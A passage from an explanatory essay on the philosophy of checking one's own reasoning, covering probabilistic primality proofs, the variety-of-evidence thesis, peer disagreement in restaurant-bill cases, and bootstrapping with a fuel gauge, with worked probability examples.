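which can never be less than *p*. After about 21 bases a broken program is a likelier explanation for a wrong result than an unlucky choice of bases, and further runs achieve almost nothing. Cryptographers often aim for an error rate of 2⁻¹²⁸, which would take 64 bases, but on this estimate the actual rate would be more than 2⁸⁰ times higher. Memory that detects and corrects its own errors solves most of the problem. Running the test more times doesn't, because the ceiling of 1 − s applies to computers as well as to Ines. It's just much higher.

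### Is passing the test a proof?

A number that passes a long series of randomized primality tests is overwhelmingly likely to be prime, but mathematicians don't accept this as a proof. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002) and several other papers that they have no good reason connected with knowledge or truth for refusing.

Mathematicians accept some proofs without being certain they are correct, so certainty alone doesn't explain why they prefer proofs to the Miller–Rabin test. For example, they accept the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, a family of algebraic structures, although its proof runs to about 10,000 pages by dozens of people and almost certainly contains some mistakes. Fifteen random bases reduce the test's chance of accepting a composite number to less than one in a billion, and few people would claim that much confidence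 in a 10,000-page argument. Perhaps a proof gives certainty as long as nobody has made a mistake, whereas the test can go wrong through bad luck alone. Fallis replied that mathematicians often publish proofs with steps missing, so these don't provide that kind of certainty either.

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, accepts all of this but thinks Fallis overlooked a difference. A mathematician can become convinced by an ordinary proof by following its steps, even if she doesn't trust the author at all. Easwaran calls such a proof *transferable*. The Miller–Rabin test isn't transferable, because a reader who sees a list of bases has to trust that the author chose them at random. A dishonest author could list the 18 bases for which 91 passes the test and leave out the 72 for which it fails.

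Making everyone use the same published list of random-looking bases wouldn't help, because an author who needed to show only that some member of a large set is prime could search the set for a composite that passes the test with those bases. A reader can choose her own random bases and run the test herself, but then she is producing new evidence rather than following the author's argument. Easwaran compares this to repeating a scientific experiment. He thinks transferability explains what mathematicians do, but he leaves open whether they ought to insist on it. Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, acknowledged that his earlier arguments considered only what individual mathematicians want from a proof.

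Transferability matters to the reader of a paper, but it doesn't reduce what the person who runs the test can learn from it, because she knows how she chose the bases. Another objection does concern her. *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* compares her to someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets. Most epistemologists deny that this person knows her ticket has lost before she hears the result, even though it almost certainly has. If high probability isn't enough for knowledge there, perhaps it isn't enough for knowing that a number is prime.

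Easwaran had already pointed out that the two cases differ. The lottery player starts out with a high probability that her ticket lost, but she does nothing to test it. Her evidence is that there are a million tickets and one winner, and it would be exactly the same if her ticket had won. The Miller–Rabin test is a check because a composite number will very probably fail it. A pass therefore raises the probability that a number is prime, whether or not it is enough for knowledge.

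### Is a different source always better than the same one?

Repeating a check soon stops helping if the same errors recur, so it seems best to use a different check each time. The *variety-of-evidence thesis* in philosophy holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than evidence of a single kind. Scientists act on this thesis when they measure the same quantity with different instruments. But Bovens and Hartmann (2002) showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that it has exceptions.

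Imagine a meter that is supposed to light up when a water sample contains lead. The meter has a 20% chance of working, in which case it is always right. If it's broken, it lights up at random on 20% of tests, whether or not there is lead. Suppose that before the test we think the water is as likely to contain lead as not. If the meter lights up, the probability of lead rises to 69%. We can now test the water again with the same meter, or with another of the same make that may or may not be broken.

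The probability of lead is 84% if the second meter lights up too, but 88% if the first meter lights up again, so the repeat is better evidence. A broken meter rarely lights up twice in a row, so a second light suggests that the meter works, which makes the first light more trustworthy too. With two meters, each light is evidence about only one of them.

Bovens and Hartmann worked out exactly when this happens. Let *r* be the probability that an instrument works, and *a* the probability that a broken one gives a positive result. Two positive results from separate instruments are better than two from the same one if

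1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0

With the lead meters, the left-hand side is 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.28, so matching results from a single meter raise confidence more than matching results from separate meters. This can happen only if *a* and *r* are both below one half, meaning that the instrument is more likely broken than not and that a broken one gives mostly negative results.

The exception also depends on an assumption about how instruments break. Bovens and Hartmann assume that a broken instrument makes a new random error each time. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, find this strange and, following earlier work by Claveau, assume instead that a broken instrument is stuck on one answer. If one broken meter in five has its light stuck on, and the others have it stuck off, a first light still raises the probability of lead to 69%. A second light from the same meter leaves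 it at 69%, because a working meter and one stuck on would both light up again. A light from a different meter raises it to 84%, as before.

Using the same meter twice, rather than two separate meters, makes two positive results more likely whether or not there is lead, because both results depend on the same mechanism. Whether this strengthens or weakens the evidence for lead depends on which probability rises by the larger factor. If the meters flicker at random, two positive results become 1.8 times as likely when there is lead and only 1.25 times as likely when there is none. If the meters get stuck, the figures are 2.8 and 6.25, so false alarms rise by the larger factor. In Ines's case, a forgotten carry is like the random flicker, and the smudged receipt is like the stuck light.

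Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, consider sources that are biased but still informative, such as drug trials paid for by the manufacturer. In their model, repeating the same kind of trial raises confidence more than switching to another if a positive result has a higher Bayes factor when it comes from a biased trial than from an unbiased one. Suppose an unbiased trial detects half of all effective drugs and wrongly approves 10% of useless ones, while a biased trial detects every effective drug and wrongly approves 15% of useless ones. The Bayes factor is then 5 for the unbiased trial and 6.7 for the biased one. A second positive result makes us more suspicious that the trial is biased, which in this case strengthens the evidence that the drug works. With the lead meter, repetition helped for the opposite reason, by making us more confident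 that the source was sound.

If broken instruments get stuck on one result, Claveau and Grenier prove that two fully independent instruments always give stronger evidence than one. But variety can also mean testing different predictions of a hypothesis, and they find that this can make the evidence weaker. In a medical version of one of their examples, a disease produces each of two substances in the blood of a third of patients, and each is found in only 1% of healthy people. The analyzer has a 75% chance of working, and if it's broken, there is a one in three chance that it is stuck on "positive". Before testing, the patient has a 50% chance of having the disease. A positive result for one substance raises that to 79%, and running the same test again would leave it there. But a positive result from the same analyzer for the *other* substance lowers it to 67%.

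As in the line-up, the agreement makes a fault more likely. Even a patient who has the disease will usually have only one of the substances in their blood, or neither, so a working analyzer would rarely give two positive results, whereas one stuck on "positive" always would. The probability that the analyzer is stuck rises from 8% to 39% after the first positive result and to 67% after the second. If the laboratory had used a separate analyzer for the second substance, another positive result would have raised the probability of disease to 93%.

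Claveau and Grenier find that when two tests share an instrument, testing the same prediction twice gives stronger evidence than testing two different ones in 28% of the combinations of probabilities they allow. The share of real investigations could differ, since some combinations are much more common than others. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is a good rule of thumb but not a law.

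Claveau also argued that making two sources gradually more independent can weaken the support they give, even if complete independence would be better than none. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, found that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent in two ways. When Landes replaced it with one that avoids these problems, the counterexamples disappeared. His criticism doesn't affect the lead meter or the blood tests, which involve no partial independence. In both, the result depends on what a broken instrument does when someone uses it again.

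## Does careful checking entitle me to keep my answer when a friend disagrees?

Ines's friend might add up the same receipts and get 86.60. If she has added them only once, she should presumably take him seriously. If she has added them ten times by several methods and always got 92.60, she may be inclined to conclude that he is wrong. Philosophers have mostly used the example of a restaurant bill to debate whether checking justifies this conclusion.

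### Forty-three dollars or forty-five

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes a case in which I have finished dinner with four friends. We can all see the total on the bill, and we agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. I work out the shares in my head and become highly confident that we each owe $43. One of my friends does the same and becomes highly confident that we each owe $45. She and I have done this together many times. We nearly always agree, and when we don't, she is right as often as I am. Neither of us is especially tired or has drunk more wine than the other, and neither felt more or less sure than usual about this sum.

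Christensen thinks I should lose confidence in $43 and gain confidence in $45 until I consider them about equally likely. A made-up example gives the same result. Suppose each of us gets one mental sum in ten wrong, and ten wrong answers are equally likely. I was 90% confident in my answer before my friend gave hers. Now each of us has a 47.6% chance of being right, and there is a 4.8% chance that we are both wrong.

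Suppose I do a sum and get $43, and my friend gets a different answer. Christensen grants that her answer is evidence that she made a mistake, but it's equally good evidence that I did. Similarly, if my watch reads 4:10 and hers reads 4:20, and both are year-old Acmes that have kept good time, wearing one of them is no reason to trust it more.

My reasoning is part of me in a way that my watch is not, so Christensen adds an argument from my own point of view. He imagines two weather forecasters with equally good records who are about to study the same data. Before they begin, they ask themselves who would be more likely to be wrong if they disagreed, and each has to answer that they are equally likely to be wrong. Each also knows in advance that, if they do disagree, she will have reasoning for her own forecast that she finds convincing. Having that reasoning later therefore gives her no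 reason to think the other forecaster is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose a friend and I each work out our share of a restaurant bill and get different answers. If I thought beforehand that we were equally likely to be at fault in any disagreement, the fact that we now disagree gives me no reason to favor my answer. Adam Elga argued, using the example of two friends judging horse races, that if I could favor my own answer whenever we disagreed, I could eventually conclude that I was the better judge just from our disagreements, without checking who was right.

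Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls the principle behind this verdict *Independence*. Under this principle, when I assess how far to trust someone's belief in order to decide whether to change my own, I should not rely on the reasoning that led me to mine. So I can't argue that my friend is wrong because the answer is $43. I also can't rule out $45 on the grounds that our shares came to $42.87 before rounding, because that figure comes from the same calculation. But if she agrees on the $42.87 and still insists on $45, I can use that figure as a reason to distrust her answer, since we disagree only about the rounding.

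Independence does allow me to use facts about my reasoning and hers. Christensen later gave the example of a friend who is bad at sums involving 7s. If today's bill contains three 7s, I can trust her answer less, even though I learned about the 7s from the same figures we are arguing about.

Philosophers with *conciliatory* views think I should usually lose a lot of confidence when a peer disagrees with me, while those with *steadfast* views think I often need not. Christensen thinks the two camps divide over Independence, because my own reasoning about a disputed question will tend to favor my side. Even steadfast philosophers usually concede that I should lose a lot of confidence when a peer disagrees about a sum I did once in my head, but they deny that this case shows how to respond to disagreement in general.

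### Is my own second answer like a friend's?

If my friend's answer of $45 is evidence against my $43, then her getting $43 too would have been evidence for it. Suppose I am 92% confident of a claim, having already allowed for my tendency to make mistakes, and then learn that a peer is 91% confident of it. Christensen thinks I should become more than 92% confident, because her near agreement is evidence that I didn't blunder. So being conciliatory doesn't always mean moving toward the other person's figure.

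The fact that I reached an answer gives me no further evidence that it's right. In Christensen's example, I do some calculations in my head and become reasonably confident that the answer is 43. Reflecting that I just got 43 shouldn't change my confidence at all, whereas learning that a reliable friend got 43 should raise it. As in his example of Alice and Ben, one person's thinking can check another's but can't check itself.

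This holds only for the reflection, not for a fresh calculation, even though a second 43 is also a fact about what I believe. Once I have got 43, I will notice that I got it whether or not it's correct, so noticing it has a Bayes factor of 1, whereas a new calculation, like Ines's second sheet, could have come out differently.

Christensen's treatment of careful checking also requires the narrower reading. He thinks that someone who has worked out a share many times, always with the same result, should be extremely confident of it, because she would be very unlikely to get the same wrong answer every time. That confidence would be unjustified if a new calculation that gave 43 added no evidence, since ten such calculations would then add none either.

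A friend's answer doesn't automatically count as a check, either. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, credits the philosopher Hartry Field with pointing out that if I know two people will respond to some evidence in the same way, their answers are one piece of evidence, not two, even if neither has influenced the other. If my friend were certain to make all the same mistakes as me, their agreement would add no evidence.

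### The friend who was just as careful

Christensen calls his next case Careful Checking. My friend and I are splitting another bill, which shows the total in clear figures. This time I do the sum with pencil and paper and check it, then redo it on a well-tested calculator and check the result in a few different ways. I feel alert throughout and get $43 every time. My friend then says she got $45. I saw her writing down numbers and pressing buttons on a calculator, and she assures me that she worked slowly, felt clear-headed and kept getting the same answer.

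Many people feel that I should hardly change my mind, and that something must have gone wrong with her. Christensen largely shares this intuition, but it seems to conflict with Independence, because I suspect her only for saying $45, and I think $45 is wrong only because I calculated $43.

In a passage that Christensen quotes, Ernest Sosa says of a similar opponent, "Only based on our disagreement can I now demote him." Jennifer Lackey thinks such cases show why Christensen should give up Independence. In *A justificationist view of disagreement’s epistemic significance*, Lackey (2008) argues that disagreement by itself requires a person to change her mind in some cases but not others, depending on how much justified confidence she had beforehand and what she knows about her own situation.

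Christensen agrees that I can keep my answer, but he argues that I can defend keeping it without appealing to my calculation. I know I used an extremely reliable method. If two people use such methods on the same problem and honestly report their results, they will almost never disagree. My friend and I disagree, so it's likely that one of us didn't use a reliable method or isn't being honest.

Our disagreement could have several explanations. One of us may be joking, or lying as part of a psychological experiment. One of us may be drunk or exhausted and have only appeared to check. Or some strange mental malfunction may have led one of us to the same wrong answer by every method. I know that I'm not joking, and I can be fairly sure that I was paying attention and haven't taken any drugs. I can be much less sure of these things about my friend.

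Lackey calls this kind of knowledge *personal information*. Her examples, in a passage Besong quotes in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, are knowing that I'm not depressed, exhausted or suffering side effects from medication. Christensen extends the term to include knowing that I am sincere. I can rule out more of these problems in myself than in my friend, so she is more likely to be the one at fault.

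This argument doesn't use the figure $43, and I could have made it before the waiter brought the bill. It relies on facts about how I reasoned but doesn't assume that I reasoned correctly, so it is consistent with Independence.

### Why personal information hardly helps after one mental sum

An obvious objection is that I had the same personal information after doing one sum in my head, since I knew then too that I wasn't joking or drunk. The main difference now is that I am more confident of $43, so perhaps I am relying on my calculation after all.

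Christensen replies that the two cases differ in which explanations of the disagreement are likely. People often slip in mental arithmetic without noticing, so a slip is by far the most likely explanation for disagreement after one mental sum. My personal information can't rule out that I slipped, only some exotic possibilities that were already very unlikely. Careful checking nearly eliminates ordinary slips, which leaves the exotic explanations as the main candidates.

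Suppose, to use invented numbers, that my friend's answer has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong for an exotic reason, and that what I know about myself lowers the chance to one in ten thousand for mine. If we ignore cases in which we are both wrong, an exotic error is then about ten times as likely to be my friend's as mine.

| | One mental sum each | Careful checking by both |
|---|---|---|
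| Chance that I slipped | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that she slipped | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of an exotic error by me | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of an exotic error by her | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Probability that she is the one at fault | 50.2% | 91% |

If I knew as little about myself as I know about her, the last row would be 50% in both columns. When my friend has checked as carefully as I have, my checking gives me an advantage only by making my personal information more useful. If I knew that she had done one quick sum in her head, my checking would count directly in my favor.

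Christensen describes a similar effect with almanacs. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the other 1% are right only 1% of the time. Mine comes from a publisher I know to be reliable. If a stranger's almanac contradicts mine on one question, my confidence in my almanac's answer should fall from 98% to about 60%. But if the two disagree on all of the first 17 questions I look up, the stranger's is almost certainly one of the terrible ones, since I know mine isn't. I can then go back to trusting all 17 of my almanac's answers, including the first.

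Besong worries that personal information could excuse dogmatism. He reads Lackey as saying that if I have very high justified confidence in a belief, and I know more about my own state of mind than about my peer's, then my peer's disagreement gives me no reason to change the belief. I nearly always know more about my own state of mind, so I could nearly always ignore disagreement about such beliefs.

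Besong's counterexample, adapted from an older one, involves a teacher named Keith who sees a man hide a library book under his coat. Keith recognizes him as his student Tom Grabit and calls out "Tom," and the man runs away. Keith's colleague Terence then tells him that Tom has an identical twin and had said he would be thousands of miles away that day. Keith knows he was sober and attentive, and he can't be as sure about Terence. But it would be unreasonable for him to remain just as confident that the thief was Tom.

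Christensen's argument doesn't imply this, because in his account personal information helps only against the explanations it can rule out. Being alert doesn't make it less likely that Keith saw the twin, and looking at the thief ten more times wouldn't have helped either.

The diners could have this kind of problem too. Suppose a friend and I are splitting a bill of $71.20, a figure Christensen uses. With a 20% tip, each share is $42.72, or $43 rounded up. With a 25% tip, it's $44.50, or $45 rounded up. If I think we agreed on 20% and my friend thinks we agreed on 25%, we can both be honest and sober and keep checking our sums without ever agreeing.

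Careful Checking stipulates that both friends are working on the same problem, but real diners can't be sure of that. Suppose my friend and I each have a 1% chance of having misremembered the tip. Adding this to the figures for careful checking lowers the probability that she is the one at fault from 91% to 52%. I should therefore ask what tip she used before concluding that she is drunk or joking.

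### A share larger than the whole bill

In another version of the restaurant case, my friend says we each owe $450, which is more than the total bill. Christensen thinks I can more or less ignore this. My natural justification is that a share can't be larger than the whole bill, but that is also my reason for thinking $450 is wrong, so I seem to be violating Independence again.

Christensen replies that comparing an answer with the bill is a different kind of reasoning from calculating a share. Schools teach children common-sense checks like this to catch mistakes in arithmetic, and these checks are much more reliable than mental sums. If I had got $450 myself, I would have compared it with the bill and rejected it. My friend almost certainly didn't make this comparison, so I have reason to think my method was better than hers.

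This is an independent check, since a slip in multiplying or dividing wouldn't affect my comparison of $450 with the total. But it can't help me choose between $43 and $45, because both are less than the bill.

Christensen argues that being very confident to begin with doesn't by itself entitle me to dismiss $450. His example is a lottery with a million tickets. Each ticket shows three six-digit numbers, and their sum is the number entered in the draw. My friend has one ticket, so I am 99.9999% confident that she hasn't won. I add up her numbers in my head and find that the sum doesn't match the winning number. Then she adds them up and tells me that she has won.

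If I can rule out that she is joking, I should become much less confident that she has lost. Suppose we each get one sum in ten wrong, and a wrong sum is equally likely to be any number in the lottery. My sum didn't match the winning number, which lowers the probability that she has won from one in a million to about one in ten million. But if her ticket lost, she would have been extremely unlikely to get the winning number by mistake, so her announcement raises the probability to about 47%.

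I can sometimes reasonably ignore a friend's disagreement when I start out highly confident, but in other cases even greater confidence doesn't entitle me to. My friend and I agree about the odds of winning the lottery, but we disagree about a sum, and I have no reason to think I added better than she did.

The fact that $450 is obviously wrong isn't enough to justify dismissing it. To show this, Christensen imagines that my friend and I are both savants who can tell at a glance whether an eight-digit number is prime. We are extremely accurate but not infallible, and our records are equally good. If a number looks prime to me but not to her, I should become less confident, even though my answer still seems obvious to me.

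### Does Independence throw away the evidence?

Kelly has a simpler explanation for why I can ignore my friend's answer of $450. I know the total on the bill, and given that evidence it would be absurd to take $450 seriously. Kelly thinks conciliatory views are mistaken because they leave out such evidence. He is arguing against the *equal weight view*, which holds that I should give a peer's opinion the same weight as my own.

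Christensen restates Kelly's main example using two peers named Right and Wrong. They study the same evidence, which makes some claim 20% likely. Right concludes that the claim is 20% likely, but Wrong misjudges the evidence and says 80%. According to the equal weight view, both should move to 50% once they learn each other's answers. Kelly objects that this result depends only on what the two of them happened to think, and that it's strange for the evidence to stop mattering once they compare answers.

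Kelly doesn't claim that Right can ignore Wrong, though in an earlier paper he was more skeptical that Right must take Wrong's opinion into account. If a mathematician finds a correct proof of a famous conjecture, but her colleagues each independently tell her it's flawed, he thinks she should lose some confidence even though she is right. On his *total evidence view*, what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and the opinions of one's peers. Right should therefore end up below 50%.

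Christensen replies that a conciliatory view covers only how people should respond to one kind of evidence, a peer's disagreement. Following it doesn't guarantee that their beliefs will be rational if they have already misjudged the other evidence. Right assessed the original evidence correctly and then took account of a disagreement that happened to be misleading, so her 50% is reasonable. Wrong's 50% isn't, because he still hasn't corrected his mistake about the original evidence.

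Suppose the evidence supports 20%, Right answers 20%, Wrong answers 80%, and both move to 50% after learning each other's opinion. Kelly finds it odd that 50% should be reasonable for Right but not for Wrong, since they now have the same evidence and know both opinions. Christensen answers that a person's own verdict isn't further evidence for that person. Right therefore has the original evidence, which points to 20%, and Wrong's opinion, which pulls her toward 80%. Wrong should rely on the original evidence and Right's opinion, which both point to 20%. A third person who learned both opinions would end up between 20% and 50%, as Kelly says.

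To show that a fact can matter to one person's reasoning and not to another's, Christensen imagines taking part in a drug trial. There is a 50% chance that he has taken a pill that causes mistakes in algebra. This should make him less confident of his solution to an algebra problem, but it makes no difference to anyone else solving the same problem.

Christensen also argues that Kelly's approach needs some form of Independence. If the bill is $71.20 and we are adding a 20% tip, each person's share must be $43 and can't be $45. If I gave that calculation its full weight, no amount of disagreement could count against it. Yet Christensen thinks it would be grossly irrational for me to remain just as confident if I were dining with 17 people who were brilliant at mental arithmetic and all got $45. I can take their disagreement seriously only if I set my own calculation at least partly aside.

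Kelly could reply that someone who has judged the evidence correctly is usually better justified in thinking so than someone who has misjudged it. This is plausible for the mathematician, who can point to every step of her proof. It's much less plausible after one mental sum, because the friend who got $45 finds her own reasoning just as convincing. If I have a written calculation, I can show it to her, and she may find a mistake in it. But then I am checking my answer again rather than relying on having been right the first time.

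### Going through the motions

In Careful Checking, I am entitled to keep my answer only if I really checked it. One of Christensen's exotic explanations for our disagreement is that one of us was exhausted or drunk and managed only "the external motions" of recalculating. He thinks I can be very sure that I was paying attention.

Careful checking does not seem to be enough to entitle me to keep my answer. Christensen imagines a drug trial in which the people who take the active pill feel as clear-headed as ever. In the story, he later watches recordings of himself heatedly defending answers that are plainly wrong. Attention can also lapse without drugs. By the third time I add up the same figures, I know I am supposed to get $43, and I may write it down without really doing the sum.

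In that case my repeated answers would all have been $43 even if the first was wrong, so they would add no evidence to my first mental sum. I would still *think* I had used an extremely reliable method, so the argument for trusting myself over my friend would seem just as good to me as if I had really checked.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that I checked my answer without paying attention, and a 10% chance that my friend did the same with hers. Suppose also that inattentive checking catches none of the slips that people make in 10% of mental sums. This adds a 0.5% chance that I made an error and a 1% chance that she did. If the other figures for careful checking stay the same, the probability that she is the one who is wrong falls from 91% to 68%.

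I can't fully solve this problem by thinking harder about how attentive I was, because I may misjudge that too. Christensen discusses a man named Isaac who loathes his country's president and is convinced the president is a habitual liar. Isaac knows his loathing may have distorted this judgment, but it may also distort his assessment of his own reliability. Christensen thinks Isaac should become less confident, but Christensen has no worked-out account of how much. A diner who wants to be right has a milder form of Isaac's problem.

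It helps to use a check that doesn't depend on my attention at every step. If I type in the bill and the tip correctly, a calculator will show the right share even if I'm bored, and I only have to read the display.

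## Can a reasoner show that it is reliable by agreeing with itself?

A diner who doubts a calculator can test it on sums whose answers she already knows. If she knew no such answers, she could judge it only by its own results. In "Reliabilism Leveled" (2000), the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver who judges her fuel gauge this way and concludes that it is reliable. Almost everyone who has written about the case thinks she has learned nothing about the gauge, but they disagree about where her reasoning goes wrong.

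### Ten readings of a fuel gauge

Roxanne's gauge does in fact work, but she has no evidence that it does, and none that it doesn't. She can't see into the tank. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, adds that her brother may drive the car or partly refill it each day before she looks, so the readings follow no pattern that could give her a clue. On the first day she reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
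2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge's reading matches what is in the tank.

She gets the first line by looking at the dashboard and the second by believing the gauge. The third follows from the other two. On the second day the gauge reads "¼", she believes the tank is a quarter full, and she records another match. After ten days she has ten matches and no errors, so she infers that the gauge is reliable.

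She would have recorded ten matches with any gauge, even one whose needle moved at random, because she compared the readings only with beliefs about the tank that she got from the gauge. Comparing the readings with a dipstick could have shown her a mismatch.

Vogel meant this as a counterexample to *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly leads to true beliefs. The believer doesn't need to know that the process is reliable. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so the first line is justified. Her gauge is reliable too, so trusting it is a reliable way to form beliefs about the tank, and the second line is justified. The third follows by deduction, which never leads from true beliefs to a false one. Reliabilists also usually accept induction from a good track record, so they seem committed to her conclusion. Many also require that the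 believer have no evidence against the process, but Roxanne meets that condition.

Some reliabilists answer that Roxanne's procedure as a whole is unreliable, because anyone using it would reach a favorable verdict on any gauge, good or bad. Vogel objected that every piece of reasoning belongs to many types of process, some reliable and some not, and that reliabilists have no principled way to pick the type that matters. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, replies that reliabilists face this problem anyway. For example, someone who recognizes a maple through a window is using a reliable process, identifying a tree by sight, but also an unreliable one, identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. This reply seems fair, but reliabilists still have to explain how reliable steps can add up to an unreliable procedure.

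Stewart Cohen argued in "Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge" (2002) that the problem arises not just for reliabilism but for any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable. Many philosophers who reject reliabilism think the senses can do this. On their view, if a table looks red to me, I am justified in believing that it is red unless I have reason to distrust my eyes. I don't need to have tested my color vision first.

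Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, imagines a viewer who tests her own color vision while someone across the room holds up colored cards. The first card looks red to her, so she believes that it is red, and she notes that it looks the color it is. She does the same with the rest, and after enough cards she concludes that her color vision is reliable. This seems too easy a way to find out that she isn't color-blind.

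### What does it cost to reject a step?

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, sets out Roxanne's reasoning as four premises and a conclusion:

1. On the first day, Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full.
2. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge was right that day.
3. If so, she is justified in believing that it made no errors in ten days.
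4. If so, she is justified in believing that it is reliable.
5. Therefore, she is justified in believing that it is reliable.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises, and each has a price.

Rejecting premise 2 means giving up *closure*, the principle that if I am justified in believing one thing and can tell that another follows from it, I also have justification for believing the second. That justification doesn't have to come from the inference. For example, if a wall is red, it follows that it isn't a white wall under red light. I can't rule out that possibility just by looking, so I need some other reason to dismiss it. Without closure, Roxanne could reasonably think, "The gauge reads 'full' and the tank is full, but I have no idea whether the gauge is right."

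Small risks of error add up, so I might be justified in believing each claim in a long book and still doubt that the book is free of mistakes. This may make premise 3 seem easier to reject, but ten readings are too few for it to matter much. If Roxanne were 99% sure of each reading, and the risks were independent, she could still be 90% sure of all ten.

Someone who rejects premise 4 thinks Roxanne could justifiably believe that the gauge was right ten times out of ten while still doubting that it is reliable. Barnett supposes that the gauge has five possible readings. A gauge that gave one of them at random each day would be right ten times in a row only about once in ten million tries. So if Roxanne had good reason to believe that the gauge was right all ten times, she could hardly attribute this to luck.

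Barnett therefore rejects premise 1. On his view, Roxanne isn't justified in believing the gauge until she has reason to think it is reliable. But this requirement might also apply to our eyes and memories, and then we would have nothing to start checking with.

### An investigation that can't go badly

Titelbaum asks what Roxanne could have expected before she began. He compares her to a king who has heard from an unreliable source that Giacomo, a visiting jester, is a ladies' man. To settle the matter, the king orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests, which must be true if he is a ladies' man and convincingly invented if he isn't. Giacomo tells such tales all evening, and all of them happen to be true. The king still has no more reason to believe the rumor, because he arranged to hear such tales either way.

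Titelbaum calls an inquiry into a claim a *no-lose investigation* if it meets three conditions:

- Beforehand, the inquirer isn't justified in believing the claim.
- She knows that she won't end up justified in believing that the claim is false.
- She knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

He argues that no correct theory of justification allows such investigations, except in some odd cases, such as those involving memory loss. If reliabilism were true and Roxanne knew it, her ten days with the gauge would be a no-lose investigation. She would know in advance that she would become justified in believing the gauge was reliable if it was, and that she would find no evidence against its reliability if it wasn't.

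The conditions concern what the inquirer knows beforehand. A man who drills directly above an oil field is certain to strike oil, but his investigation isn't no-lose, because for all he knows the hole will be dry. Vogel had considered a simpler diagnosis, that Roxanne's procedure is worthless because it could have had only one result. He doubted it because anyone who checks whether she is conscious will find that she is, yet she surely knows that she is conscious. Titelbaum replies that this check doesn't meet the first condition, since anyone able to carry it out already has justification for believing that she is conscious.

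The no-lose test gives the right result in Roxanne's case, but it doesn't identify the step in her reasoning where she should have stopped. Titelbaum acknowledges that bootstrapping may have other faults.

### Which line is at fault?

Jonathan Weisberg argued in "Bootstrapping in General" (2010) that the mistake is in the final inference. Roxanne uses the gauge's readings to infer what is in the tank, then uses that to infer that the gauge is reliable. Weisberg's "No Feedback" rule, as Cohen summarizes it, blocks the last step of such a chain if the original evidence wouldn't support the final conclusion by itself. Ten readings alone are no evidence that a gauge is reliable, and Roxanne can't turn them into evidence by first drawing conclusions about the tank.

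Weisberg thought people could make this mistake even with a source they already knew to be reliable. His character Starla knows that the *Times* is reliable. She reads the first sentence of today's paper, believes it, counts it as a success for the paper, and becomes very slightly more confident that the next sentence will be true. Even this small increase in confidence is unjustified. Cohen agrees, but he thinks the explanation is simpler. Starla expected the first sentence to be true before she opened the paper, and she has learned only which sentence it was.

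Cohen also argues that the rule blocks either too much or too little. The fact that a card looks red isn't by itself evidence that I see colors correctly. So the rule would allow me to believe that the card looks red and that it is red, but not that it looks the color it is, which means giving up closure again. Weisberg could avoid this by applying the rule only to inductive steps, but bootstrapping doesn't need an inductive step. In a variation by Titelbaum, Roxanne knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. A single reading then lets her deduce that it is always right, which is no more convincing than an induction from ten readings.

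Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think that Weisberg's blanket ban is unwarranted and that modest restrictions would be enough to stop Roxanne from bootstrapping. They draw on an older discussion in the philosophy of science. In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), which they cite, Clark Glymour allows scientists to rely on parts of a theory when testing it, provided the data could have counted against the theory.

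Barnett thinks the mistake comes earlier, when Roxanne believes that the tank is full. Suppose she has no idea how much fuel there is, and thinks it equally likely that the gauge is perfect or that its needle points at random to one of five levels. When it reads "full", there is a 50% chance that it is perfect and therefore right, and a 10% chance that it is random but right by luck, so she should be 60% confident that the tank is full. Barnett calls this figure the gauge's *expected reliability*.

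If she is 60% confident of each reading, the odds that the gauge is perfect are still 1 to 1 after ten readings. But if she treats each reading as certainly correct, each one multiplies the odds by five, because a random needle would be right only a fifth of the time. After ten days the odds are almost ten million to one in favor of a perfect gauge, entirely because she believed the readings more firmly than she had reason to.

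The same explanation applies to sources that are known to be good. Barnett's character Charles knows that his barometer is either perfect or 95% reliable, and he considers these equally likely. He should therefore be 97.5% confident of each reading. If he is instead certain of each one, after a hundred days he will believe the barometer has been right a hundred times in a row. A barometer that is 95% reliable has only a 0.6% chance of being right that often, so he will conclude, without any real evidence, that his is perfect.

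For instruments, Barnett's diagnosis is the most convincing of these, because it specifies how confident Roxanne should have been and shows that, at that level of confidence, bootstrapping gives her no further reason to trust the instrument. It also preserves closure, which is difficult under Weisberg's rule.

### Is bootstrapping the price of avoiding skepticism?

If Roxanne needs a reason to trust her gauge, she can check it with a dipstick, but she has to look at the dipstick, so she may need a reason to trust her eyes as well. Cohen states the difficulty as two claims. We can't have justified beliefs from perception unless we are already justified in thinking that perception is reliable. And we can't be justified in thinking it is reliable unless we already have some justified beliefs from perception. If both are true, nobody is ever justified in believing what they see. The Internet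 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* connects this with the ancient problem of the criterion, which is how anyone could identify a good source of knowledge without already having some knowledge.

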